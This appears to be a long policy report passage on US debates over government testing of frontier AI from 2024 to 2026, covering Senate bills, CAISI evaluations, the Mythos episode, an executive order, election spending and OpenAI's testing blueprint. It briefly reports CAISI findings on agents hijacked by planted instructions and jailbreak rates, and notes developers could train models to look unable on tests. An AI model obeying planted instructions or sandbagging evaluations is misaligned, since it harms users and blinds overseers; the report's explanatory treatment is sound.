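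Americans for Responsible Innovation, which co-organised the October 2024 letter, welcomed the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails", according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. He argued that if developers were right that AI might surpass human intelligence, Congress needed to take oversight seriously. The group thus supported both a voluntary institute in 2024 and compulsory testing a year later.

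*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more favorable to the bill. MIRI is a nonprofit that works on the danger of AI escaping human control, but the post gives its author's personal view. The author supported the bill because it would give officials the information they needed to act later and because it took superintelligence seriously. But the author wanted developers to disclose information before they trained a model or used it internally, since a dangerous system could cause harm without ever being sold. The bill would partly require this, since a company that takes steps to begin training a model covered by the bill counts as its developer and would have to hand over information on request. However, the ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

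Several other statements from the same months could be mistaken for support. Encode endorsed Hawley's other AI bill that week, which would let people sue over harmful AI products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, told a House committee in December that it wanted innovation with "enforceable safeguards", a general position that an opponent of this bill could share. Daniel Ho of Stanford gave advice on how to design a law but did not endorse this one. He said that testing before release was important but insufficient, and that he wanted the government to collect reports of harm afterwards as well.

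Statements from the other side need the same caution. Thierer (2025), of the R Street Institute, urged Congress to adopt a national framework for AI eleven days before the Senate bill appeared, so he could not have been responding to the bill. In October the Chamber complained that foreign AI laws with thresholds based on computing power fall mainly on American companies. The Senate bill had a similar threshold but was meant to apply to American developers, so the complaint is little evidence of whether the Chamber would oppose it.

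NetChoice and Chamber of Progress appear to have made no public statement about the bill, though they may have lobbied against it privately. Trade associations had little reason to spend money fighting a bill that even Reason magazine thought unlikely to pass as written. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had attacked prior approval in May. It had not received a vote when its sponsors pressed for one in September 2026.

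## 2023–June 2026: the national-security case for government testing

Two months after Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommended that the White House draw up a plan for it in case voluntary testing proved inadequate. The report, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence policy, also warned against "blunt, ill-targeted, or burdensome regulation", so it shared much of the trade associations' worry about slowing American AI. Security think tanks differ from the associations mainly in believing that the government has to know what models can do, even if it never restricts one. In spring 2026 Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, brought much of the Trump administration closer to that view.

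### Tests that need classified knowledge

A company cannot easily test whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Much of the information needed to check the model's answers is classified, so the company's engineers may not be able to tell a working design from a plausible mistake. Anthropic said this was why it went in April 2024 to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the American nuclear arsenal.

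NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to look for nuclear risks. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. They wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. Because the agency could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' privacy, they tested the classifier on invented prompts. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

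The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because missing 5.2% of the harmful ones produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. The harmful share of real traffic is far smaller, since few people ask a chatbot about nuclear weapons. The test also contained only about 80 harmless prompts, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have had about a one-in-eleven chance of raising no false alarms.

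The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second step cleared them by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The project is good evidence that officials' knowledge can improve a company's safeguards, but weaker evidence for a legal duty, because Anthropic volunteered. It offered to share its approach with other developers, and a duty would matter for those that chose not to use it. The classifier works only on conversations that pass through the developer's service, so it offers no protection when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

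The argument that government should test AI because it holds classified knowledge is strongest for nuclear weapons. Much of what a biological attacker would need is in published research, though officials may know more about which steps defeated earlier weapons programmes. In cybersecurity, companies can do a great deal of testing themselves. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Defense Department, told senators that the expertise needed to assess AI was concentrated in the private sector and had rarely served national security. If he is right, government testers need the companies' knowledge of models as much as the companies need the government's knowledge of weapons.

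### Early warning

Satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo, but not whether a data centre is training a dangerous model. Matheny warned that AI lacks the usual signs that intelligence agencies use to tell harmless from hostile activity. Officials therefore depend on developers to find out what a model can do.

Developers also tend to use their best models internally before selling them. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that CAISI's testing agreements appear to cover only models meant for public release, and recommends that CAISI negotiate agreements to test internal models too. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on Noahpinion by authors from the Institute for Progress, says AI's cybersecurity abilities are doubling every five months. At that rate they would grow more than fivefold in a year, and a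 government that learned of a new ability only when a product went on sale would have little time to prepare for the next one.

CNAS, like Anthropic, thinks the government should not wait for conclusive evidence. It also expects companies to share less voluntarily as they have more to lose from openness. That expected decline in sharing is a good reason to require access to models, but a weak reason to let officials block a release, since they can issue warnings without a veto.

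### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The government also wants to know how good Chinese models are. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate them and publish the results. On 30 September, CAISI released a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss) and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies.

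Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) gives the scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper American model as GPT-5 mini.

| What CAISI compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Cybench hacking exercises | DeepSeek solved 40%, against 74% for the American model |
| Average cost of similar performance on 13 benchmarks | GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model |
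| Obeying malicious instructions planted in an agent's task | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to do so as American frontier models |
| Answering overtly malicious requests after a common trick to defeat safeguards | 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% for American models |
| Repeating inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models did so four times as often |

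The third result probably matters most to a business choosing a model. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. Giving such an agent access to company email would be risky.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates". His department's job includes promoting American industry, and American companies came out ahead in the comparison it published, which is a reason to ask how it chose the tests.

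CAISI's next large DeepSeek evaluation is some evidence against that suspicion. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on two of the nine. CAISI also reported that V4 cost less to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that a purely promotional office would be unlikely to publish.

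CAISI combined the benchmarks into one scale, on which every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored about 800, and the best American model, GPT-5.5, scored about 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task where V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Independent measurement was valuable here because the developer's own figures made its model look six months more advanced than CAISI's tests did. But CAISI needed no legal power to run those tests, since anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and the American models were on sale. The value of measuring foreign models is a reason to give CAISI more money, but it has little bearing on whether American developers should have to submit unreleased models.

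### Testing as a commercial advantage

RAND's witnesses told Congress in 2023 that testing would help American companies. Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, said that government standards and testing had made American aircraft, cars and medicines safer, which had helped them win customers' trust and then markets. He feared that one major accident could make the country lose its lead in AI, as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. CNAS makes the same comparison and names Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident in Pennsylvania. That reactor had a federal licence, though, so the example supports preventing accidents more clearly than any particular rule.

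His colleague Jeff Alstott added that tests during training would find faults when they were cheaper to fix (Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). Neither witness gave figures. A test saves time if it finds a fault that would otherwise have forced the company to withdraw its product. If the test finds nothing, it delays the company, and its only benefit is whatever reassurance customers and other officials take from the result.

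### How much the think tanks would require

Alstott went furthest, calling for an independent assessment of every model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, before and during training and again before release. He compared this to the federal review of rocket launches. Under his proposal, reviewers could hold back an unsafe model until its developer fixed it. In July 2023, CNAS (2023) also called for a regulator with the power to enforce minimum standards on frontier models. By 2025 it was asking only for a plan, softening its position over the same two years as OpenAI and Anthropic.

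The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that generally wants government to help technology develop faster, proposes that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of using AI to automate AI research. It also proposes raising CAISI's budget to at least $84 million a year and letting the office advise senior officials directly.

| Source | What it asked for | Nearest degree of obligation |
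|---|---|---|
| Matheny, June 2023 | Compulsory reports on large computing clusters, training runs and models; tests before release | Mandatory reporting, with no enforcer named for the tests |
| CNAS, July 2023 | A regulator enforcing minimum standards for development and deployment | Binding standards |
| Alstott, September 2023 | Independent assessment, with unsafe models held back | Testing with power to block |
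| CNAS, November 2025 | More money for CAISI, and a plan for compulsory tests | Voluntary testing for the time being |
| IAPS, 2026 | Agreements to test internal models | Voluntary testing |
| IFP | A transparency law and a larger CAISI | Disclosure |
| Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026 | Company-designed safeguards, disclosure and government checks | Disclosure with verification |

Most of these proposals would leave the decision to release with the developer.

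### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had used Claude Mythos Preview to find, in a few weeks, thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Many were critical, and they affected every major operating system. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

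Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, and federal agencies scrambled to get the model, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the White House objected on security grounds when Anthropic proposed expanding access from roughly 50 companies to 120.

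Until then, the early-warning argument had rested largely on forecasts. Mythos was a real example, but either side could cite it. Opponents of mandatory testing could say that the voluntary system had worked as intended, since Anthropic itself had found the danger, announced it and limited the release. Supporters could reply that a less careful company might have sold the model at once, and officials would have had no ready way to stop it.

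On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which developers would release models only once they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Other officials, including White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks, quickly played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

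Sacks argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking skills within six months whatever American laboratories did, so the country should strengthen its computer systems and leave the companies alone (Tech Policy Press). His timetable was reasonable, since CAISI had just estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind. But his argument, like Andreessen's similar one about defence, is a stronger objection to a long licensing process than to early testing.

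Administration officials also disagreed about who should be in charge. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) reported that Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly. The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled the signing at the last minute after some executives opposed the order and the president and his advisers had doubts. A leaked draft had offered the government 90 days with a model before release, which the final version cut to 30.

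### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design the classified benchmark and the voluntary review. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the benchmark covers only hacking. It would not flag a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers, so CAISI would have to catch the problem through its separate agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had recently renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities.

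The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials would check newly found software flaws, decide which were most urgent and distribute repairs. The clearinghouse drew much less attention than the review, though a warning about a model's hacking skills does little good unless somebody repairs the software.

CSIS doubted that the order would change developers' behaviour, because five of the largest had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. An article in Lawfare called the review provision "conspicuously hands-off" and compared it to a "kick the tires" period that one of the article's writers had proposed with Dean Ball. Ball, a former White House adviser, had criticised the Senate's testing bill. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to the law firm King & Spalding.

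Ten days later the government showed that it could act forcefully without a testing law. Anthropic had just released a public version of Mythos with more safeguards. On 12 June the administration used export-control powers to forbid the company to let foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model of the same class. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model from the public entirely. Bullock added that the seriousness of the flaw that prompted the decision was disputed, but that officials had apparently been caught by surprise and had used laws never meant for AI, without giving the company due process.

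This is the best evidence that testing can help a company, since a trusted review before release might have spared Anthropic a sudden withdrawal. But Anthropic's existing testing agreement with CAISI did not prevent the ban. A review gives a developer certainty only if the rest of the government has to respect the result, which would probably require a statute.

### Secrecy

In the week after the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the new scheme into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to the White House, writing that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research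 on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A critic in Tech Policy Press added that decisions made inside an intelligence agency are hard to contest.

The review scheme also stayed secret. Officials finished it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A Semafor columnist was less troubled, arguing that the methods were still too immature for the government to have much to hide.

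Some secrecy is necessary because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them or to appear unable to, and a hostile government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. But CAISI had already shown with DeepSeek V4 that an agency can keep its questions private and still publish the scores. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for independent assessors and published criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access, neither of which would require officials to reveal the test.

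### Political control and a small staff

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman she feared evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". She had some grounds for concern. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. In April it dismissed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic employee, after a few days. The order also gives the president's chief of staff a role in designing the scheme, which CSIS interpreted as putting political judgment ahead of technical expertise.

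A voluntary scheme gives a company little protection from officials who dislike it, because they can use other powers, as the Fable case showed. A law with published standards and a right of appeal would protect the company better. The order expressly creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

Some people who want CAISI to do more say it is too small. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls its funding precarious but its evaluations consistently rigorous. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand the office, less than an eighth of what IFP recommends. OpenAI later proposed a mandatory test with a deadline, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that such a requirement binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. Some would wait for a stronger agency, but Bullock wants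 the government to start before it urgently needs the expertise, which takes years to build.

### National security and public safety

An agency can make the country more secure in ways that do little for the public. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to use a model's hacking skills itself. It could also be tempted to keep a useful flaw secret, even though other countries' hospitals and banks run much of the same software. Tech Policy Press warned that a reviewed model might simply be one that American intelligence had adopted before anyone else could use it.

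The order does have a public-safety purpose, since it tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools to defend themselves, including frontier models where appropriate. But it provides no test for fraud, discrimination or a chatbot's effect on children, and an agency that hires for hacking expertise is unlikely to develop one. Even in cybersecurity, testing the model is not enough. Rob van der Veer, who founded an international project on AI security, told Goldman that models will remain fragile however much officials test them, and that companies should design their systems assuming the model can fail.

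## August 2025–November 2026: campaign money on both sides

In August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate removed the ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch the political network Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that they planned to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly candidates of either party. A rival network, Public First, followed within months, and Meta set up its own political committees. By September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to such groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Neither network nor Meta's committees listed federal testing among their main aims, although the next Congress would have to decide whether to require it.

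A super PAC may raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals and spend them to support or oppose candidates, but it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). It may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with a campaign. Each network also includes a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, so the filings show only some of the donors.

### Leading the Future

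Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million together. These donations make up about 93% of the $80.8 million listed in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White builds from FEC filings. The network told NOTUS that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but filings for that period show about $50 million from its four main donors. The network's figure includes money raised by its nonprofit, Build American AI, which outsiders cannot check.

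Some of the network's spending is also hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The network wants a single national framework for AI that overrides state laws. Its stated mission, quoted in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and the politicians who support them. The mission statement does not mention testing. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the network, has called for national rules with "strong and smart guardrails", which may or may not include mandatory testing. Build American AI came closer to addressing testing when it complained about rules run by bureaucracies without enough AI expertise,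 as Gizmodo reported. That is a fair worry about CAISI at its present size, but more money and staff would address it.

Brockman's donations were awkward for OpenAI, whose employees pressed its policy chief, Chris Lehane, about the network at a meeting in May 2026. OpenAI responded on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), saying that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group represented its views. It also said it supported "rigorous testing of powerful AI systems", but did not say whether the law should require it.

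OpenAI and Leading the Future were probably less separate than this suggests. Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the network, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. People in AI policy believed that he had also picked Vlasto to help lead it, and neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked. This makes Brockman's donation look less like a purely personal one, though it doesn't show that OpenAI directs the network's spending.

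### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Their nonprofit, Public First Action, funds three super PACs and said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By the November elections, its two partisan super PACs had spent about $26 million on congressional races.

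When Anthropic (2026) gave the nonprofit $20 million in February, it listed four priorities that the group's allies in both parties would share. They were transparency from developers, a federal framework that did not override state laws unless it was stronger, controls on chip exports, and targeted regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The last could easily include testing, but the list does not mention it. The two networks were closer on state laws than their advertising implied. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Carson accepted that a "comprehensive federal approach" could properly replace state laws.

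Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. By then the company wanted the law to require testing and independent evaluation of the most dangerous models, and to let the government block their release. A candidate could take Public First's help without agreeing to any of these measures.

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using either donation to influence an election, which surprised people who had expected the first donation to pay for advertisements. Amodei separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Including his gift, Anthropic employees had given the network's super PACs about $3.2 million by late October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

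The restriction has less effect than it appears to, because using Anthropic's money for the nonprofit's educational work lets the nonprofit spend more of its other donors' money on elections. By the end of September, the nonprofit had supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million raised by Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's terms, that $15.4 million came from other donors, whom it does not have to name. Carson told CNBC that the nonprofit's donors included employees of Google and of OpenAI, whose president had helped fund the opposing network.

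### Meta's committees

Meta concentrated on state elections. It funded super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another for California's legislative races, WYSU reported. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed four Meta committees in June 2026. Two had received $45 million and $20 million but were dormant, and recorded spending totaled $1.9 million.

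When Meta announced the largest committee in September 2025, it said it wanted to elect state politicians who would support American technology companies, AI progress and parents' control over their children's use of apps. It did not mention testing, and state legislators could not vote on a federal test. Meta was paying to shape state AI laws even though it had asked the White House that March to override them, probably because Congress might leave them in place.

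### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The two networks' largest fight was over one seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, which requires developers to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler in a heavily Democratic district where the primary would almost certainly decide the seat. Leading the Future named him as its first target the next month, when he was far from leading the field, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025).

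The network objected to an earlier version of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul then had the bill's reporting duties and penalties weakened. Leading the Future supported the final law but still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version, CNBC reported.

In an early advertisement, Leading the Future warned that laws like Bores's would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". By January it was attacking his former job at Palantir, a data company unpopular with many Democrats. The network's Democratic arm, Think Big, had spent $326,000 on the Palantir advertisement when Bores demanded that it stop, alleging that the advertisement made false statements, according to City & State (2026). Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir. The network presumably thought Manhattan Democrats would care more about Palantir than about the cost of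 complying with several states' AI laws.

Public First's Democratic arm began with $450,000 for Bores in February, when his opponents had already spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the end of May it had spent about $3 million, against about $4 million from Think Big. With less than four weeks left before the primary, it then spent roughly $12 million more. The table gives the final sums, including a contribution from former mayor Michael Bloomberg reported in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

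| Who spent | Main source of the money | Amount and side |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | $8.2 million against Bores |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | Mostly undisclosed donors | $15.0 million for Bores |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | $3.3 million for Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg | His own fortune | $10 million for Micah Lasher |

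Lasher, another state assemblyman, won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and in his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Because the top two candidates both supported the law, the result is very weak evidence of what voters thought of it.

It is also hard to argue that Bores lost because of AI money. Groups supporting him outspent Think Big by more than two to one, and Lasher had been the favourite. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes" of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Calvin is an ally of Bores on AI policy, but Leading the Future declined to celebrate, which gives his account some support. The attacks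 may still have lost Bores votes at the end, when Lasher was his main rival, and nobody can say how he would have done without either network.

White told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side would use its victory as a threat to other candidates. The race sent a mixed message, though, because it showed that writing an AI law can bring $18 million of help as well as $8 million of attacks. Nearly all the money Leading the Future spent against candidates in the 2026 elections went toward opposing Bores.

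### The November elections

Both networks had high success rates in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won theirs and two were still awaiting theirs, while Bores was the only Public First-backed candidate to have lost. But a group can reach a high success rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

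The AI networks mostly avoided close contests in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to those races, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, of which $21.3 million concerned Bores.

Many of the AI super PACs' advertisements were not about AI policy. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online advertising campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm promoted one in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Texas advertisement mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". A win by either candidate would not show that voters wanted lighter rules for AI.

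Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive November race. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. AI probably influenced some votes, but more through local opposition to data centres than through concern about untested models.

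Democrats won control of Congress (Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, including those Public First had chosen because they favoured safeguards. A national swing against Republicans explains these losses better than voters' views on AI regulation do, so the losses are weak support for Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". AI also ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites.

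AI super PACs spent too little, across too many races, to have decided who controls Congress. They spent $79 million across 68 seats, an average of about $1.2 million each, and about a third of the total went to the Bores race. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, but that count covers both AI and cryptocurrency groups, and cryptocurrency backers spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone.

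The change of control matters more for testing than the networks' win rates. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Ted Cruz, who attacked prior approval in 2025, will no longer chair the Senate committee that received the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. In the House, the Republican leader Steve Scalise, who had said that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", will lose control of the agenda. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, so a testing law would need Republican support.

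Public First may have helped a little to win Republican support for testing. Its Republican arm spent about $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy of Utah, who became the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, one of the testing bills drafted for the new Congress. Leading the Future's Republican arm supported Jay Obernolte, who had promoted the ban on state AI laws and later co-wrote the first FRONTIER Act. Both networks look for politicians who already lean toward their positions, so neither case shows that money changed a politician's views.

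Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the elections. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on the 2028 campaign to be far higher than what the industry spent in 2026.

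## June–August 2026: mandatory testing returns, tied to limits on state law

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to make federal testing compulsory. President Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews the same day. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before the public can use them, and that Congress override state laws on the same risks. In May 2025, Sam Altman had told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The proposal is consistent with his testimony, because CAISI would have no power to approve or refuse a release.

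### OpenAI's mandatory test

Under the blueprint, Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, staff, classified computers and help from other agencies' weapons experts. Developers would not have to submit models until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would then measure what each new frontier model can do, check how well its safeguards work and judge the risk of the product as the public would receive it. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain what it had done about them.

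The law would also give CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI did not propose a number of days for the deadline or a threshold for which models the law would cover.

Private assessors, certified by CAISI, would periodically examine what pre-release tests can miss, such as models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI wanted the assessors to prioritize examining recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety rules.

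| | OpenAI's licence, 2023 | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the model | A new agency, with independent experts as auditors | CAISI, with private assessors for periodic checks |
| What the model must do | Pass dangerous-capability tests | Undergo an evaluation, with no pass mark |
| If the test finds a serious danger | The agency can refuse or revoke the licence | The developer decides, and publishes its response |
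| If the test is late | The developer waits | The developer may release |

The 2023 proposal would have barred a developer from releasing a model that could break into a hospital network until it fixed the problem. Under the 2026 blueprint, the developer could sell the model and publish an explanation. It would still face some pressure, because customers and courts could read the findings, and OpenAI said the law should not give developers blanket immunity for severe harms. OpenAI also wanted to bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not had a recognised evaluation, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

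Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that OpenAI's blueprint exceeded his expectations, but that the details of implementation mattered a lot.

### Whether the test would bind anyone

The most thorough critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), concentrates on those details. It is a marked-up copy of the blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology published under the same title. Khan argues that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one. She thinks publicity and lawsuits could work for most risks but are weakest for catastrophes, because damages awarded afterwards cannot undo a biological attack.

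Khan objects mainly to the deadline, which would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose the law allows 30 days, CAISI has one qualified team that needs 20 days for each model, and three developers submit models on the same day. On day 30, all three developers may release their models, although the team is only halfway through testing the second and has not started on the third.

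She suggested a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In this example, 30 more days would let the team finish testing all three models, but the third developer would wait two months because its competitors had submitted models at the same time. A second team would be better for everyone. Khan expected hiring to be harder than buying computing power, since running tests is cheap compared with training a model and the few people who can design the tests earn much more in industry.

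Khan also questioned why OpenAI wanted private assessors at all. Governments usually license private inspectors when there is too much work for officials, as with the many cloud-computing products that federal agencies buy, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government assessors could probably start sooner, could work more easily with classified information and would not depend on fees from the companies they assessed. Khan accepted that a mixture of public and private assessors could make sense, because the work might grow as companies released more versions.

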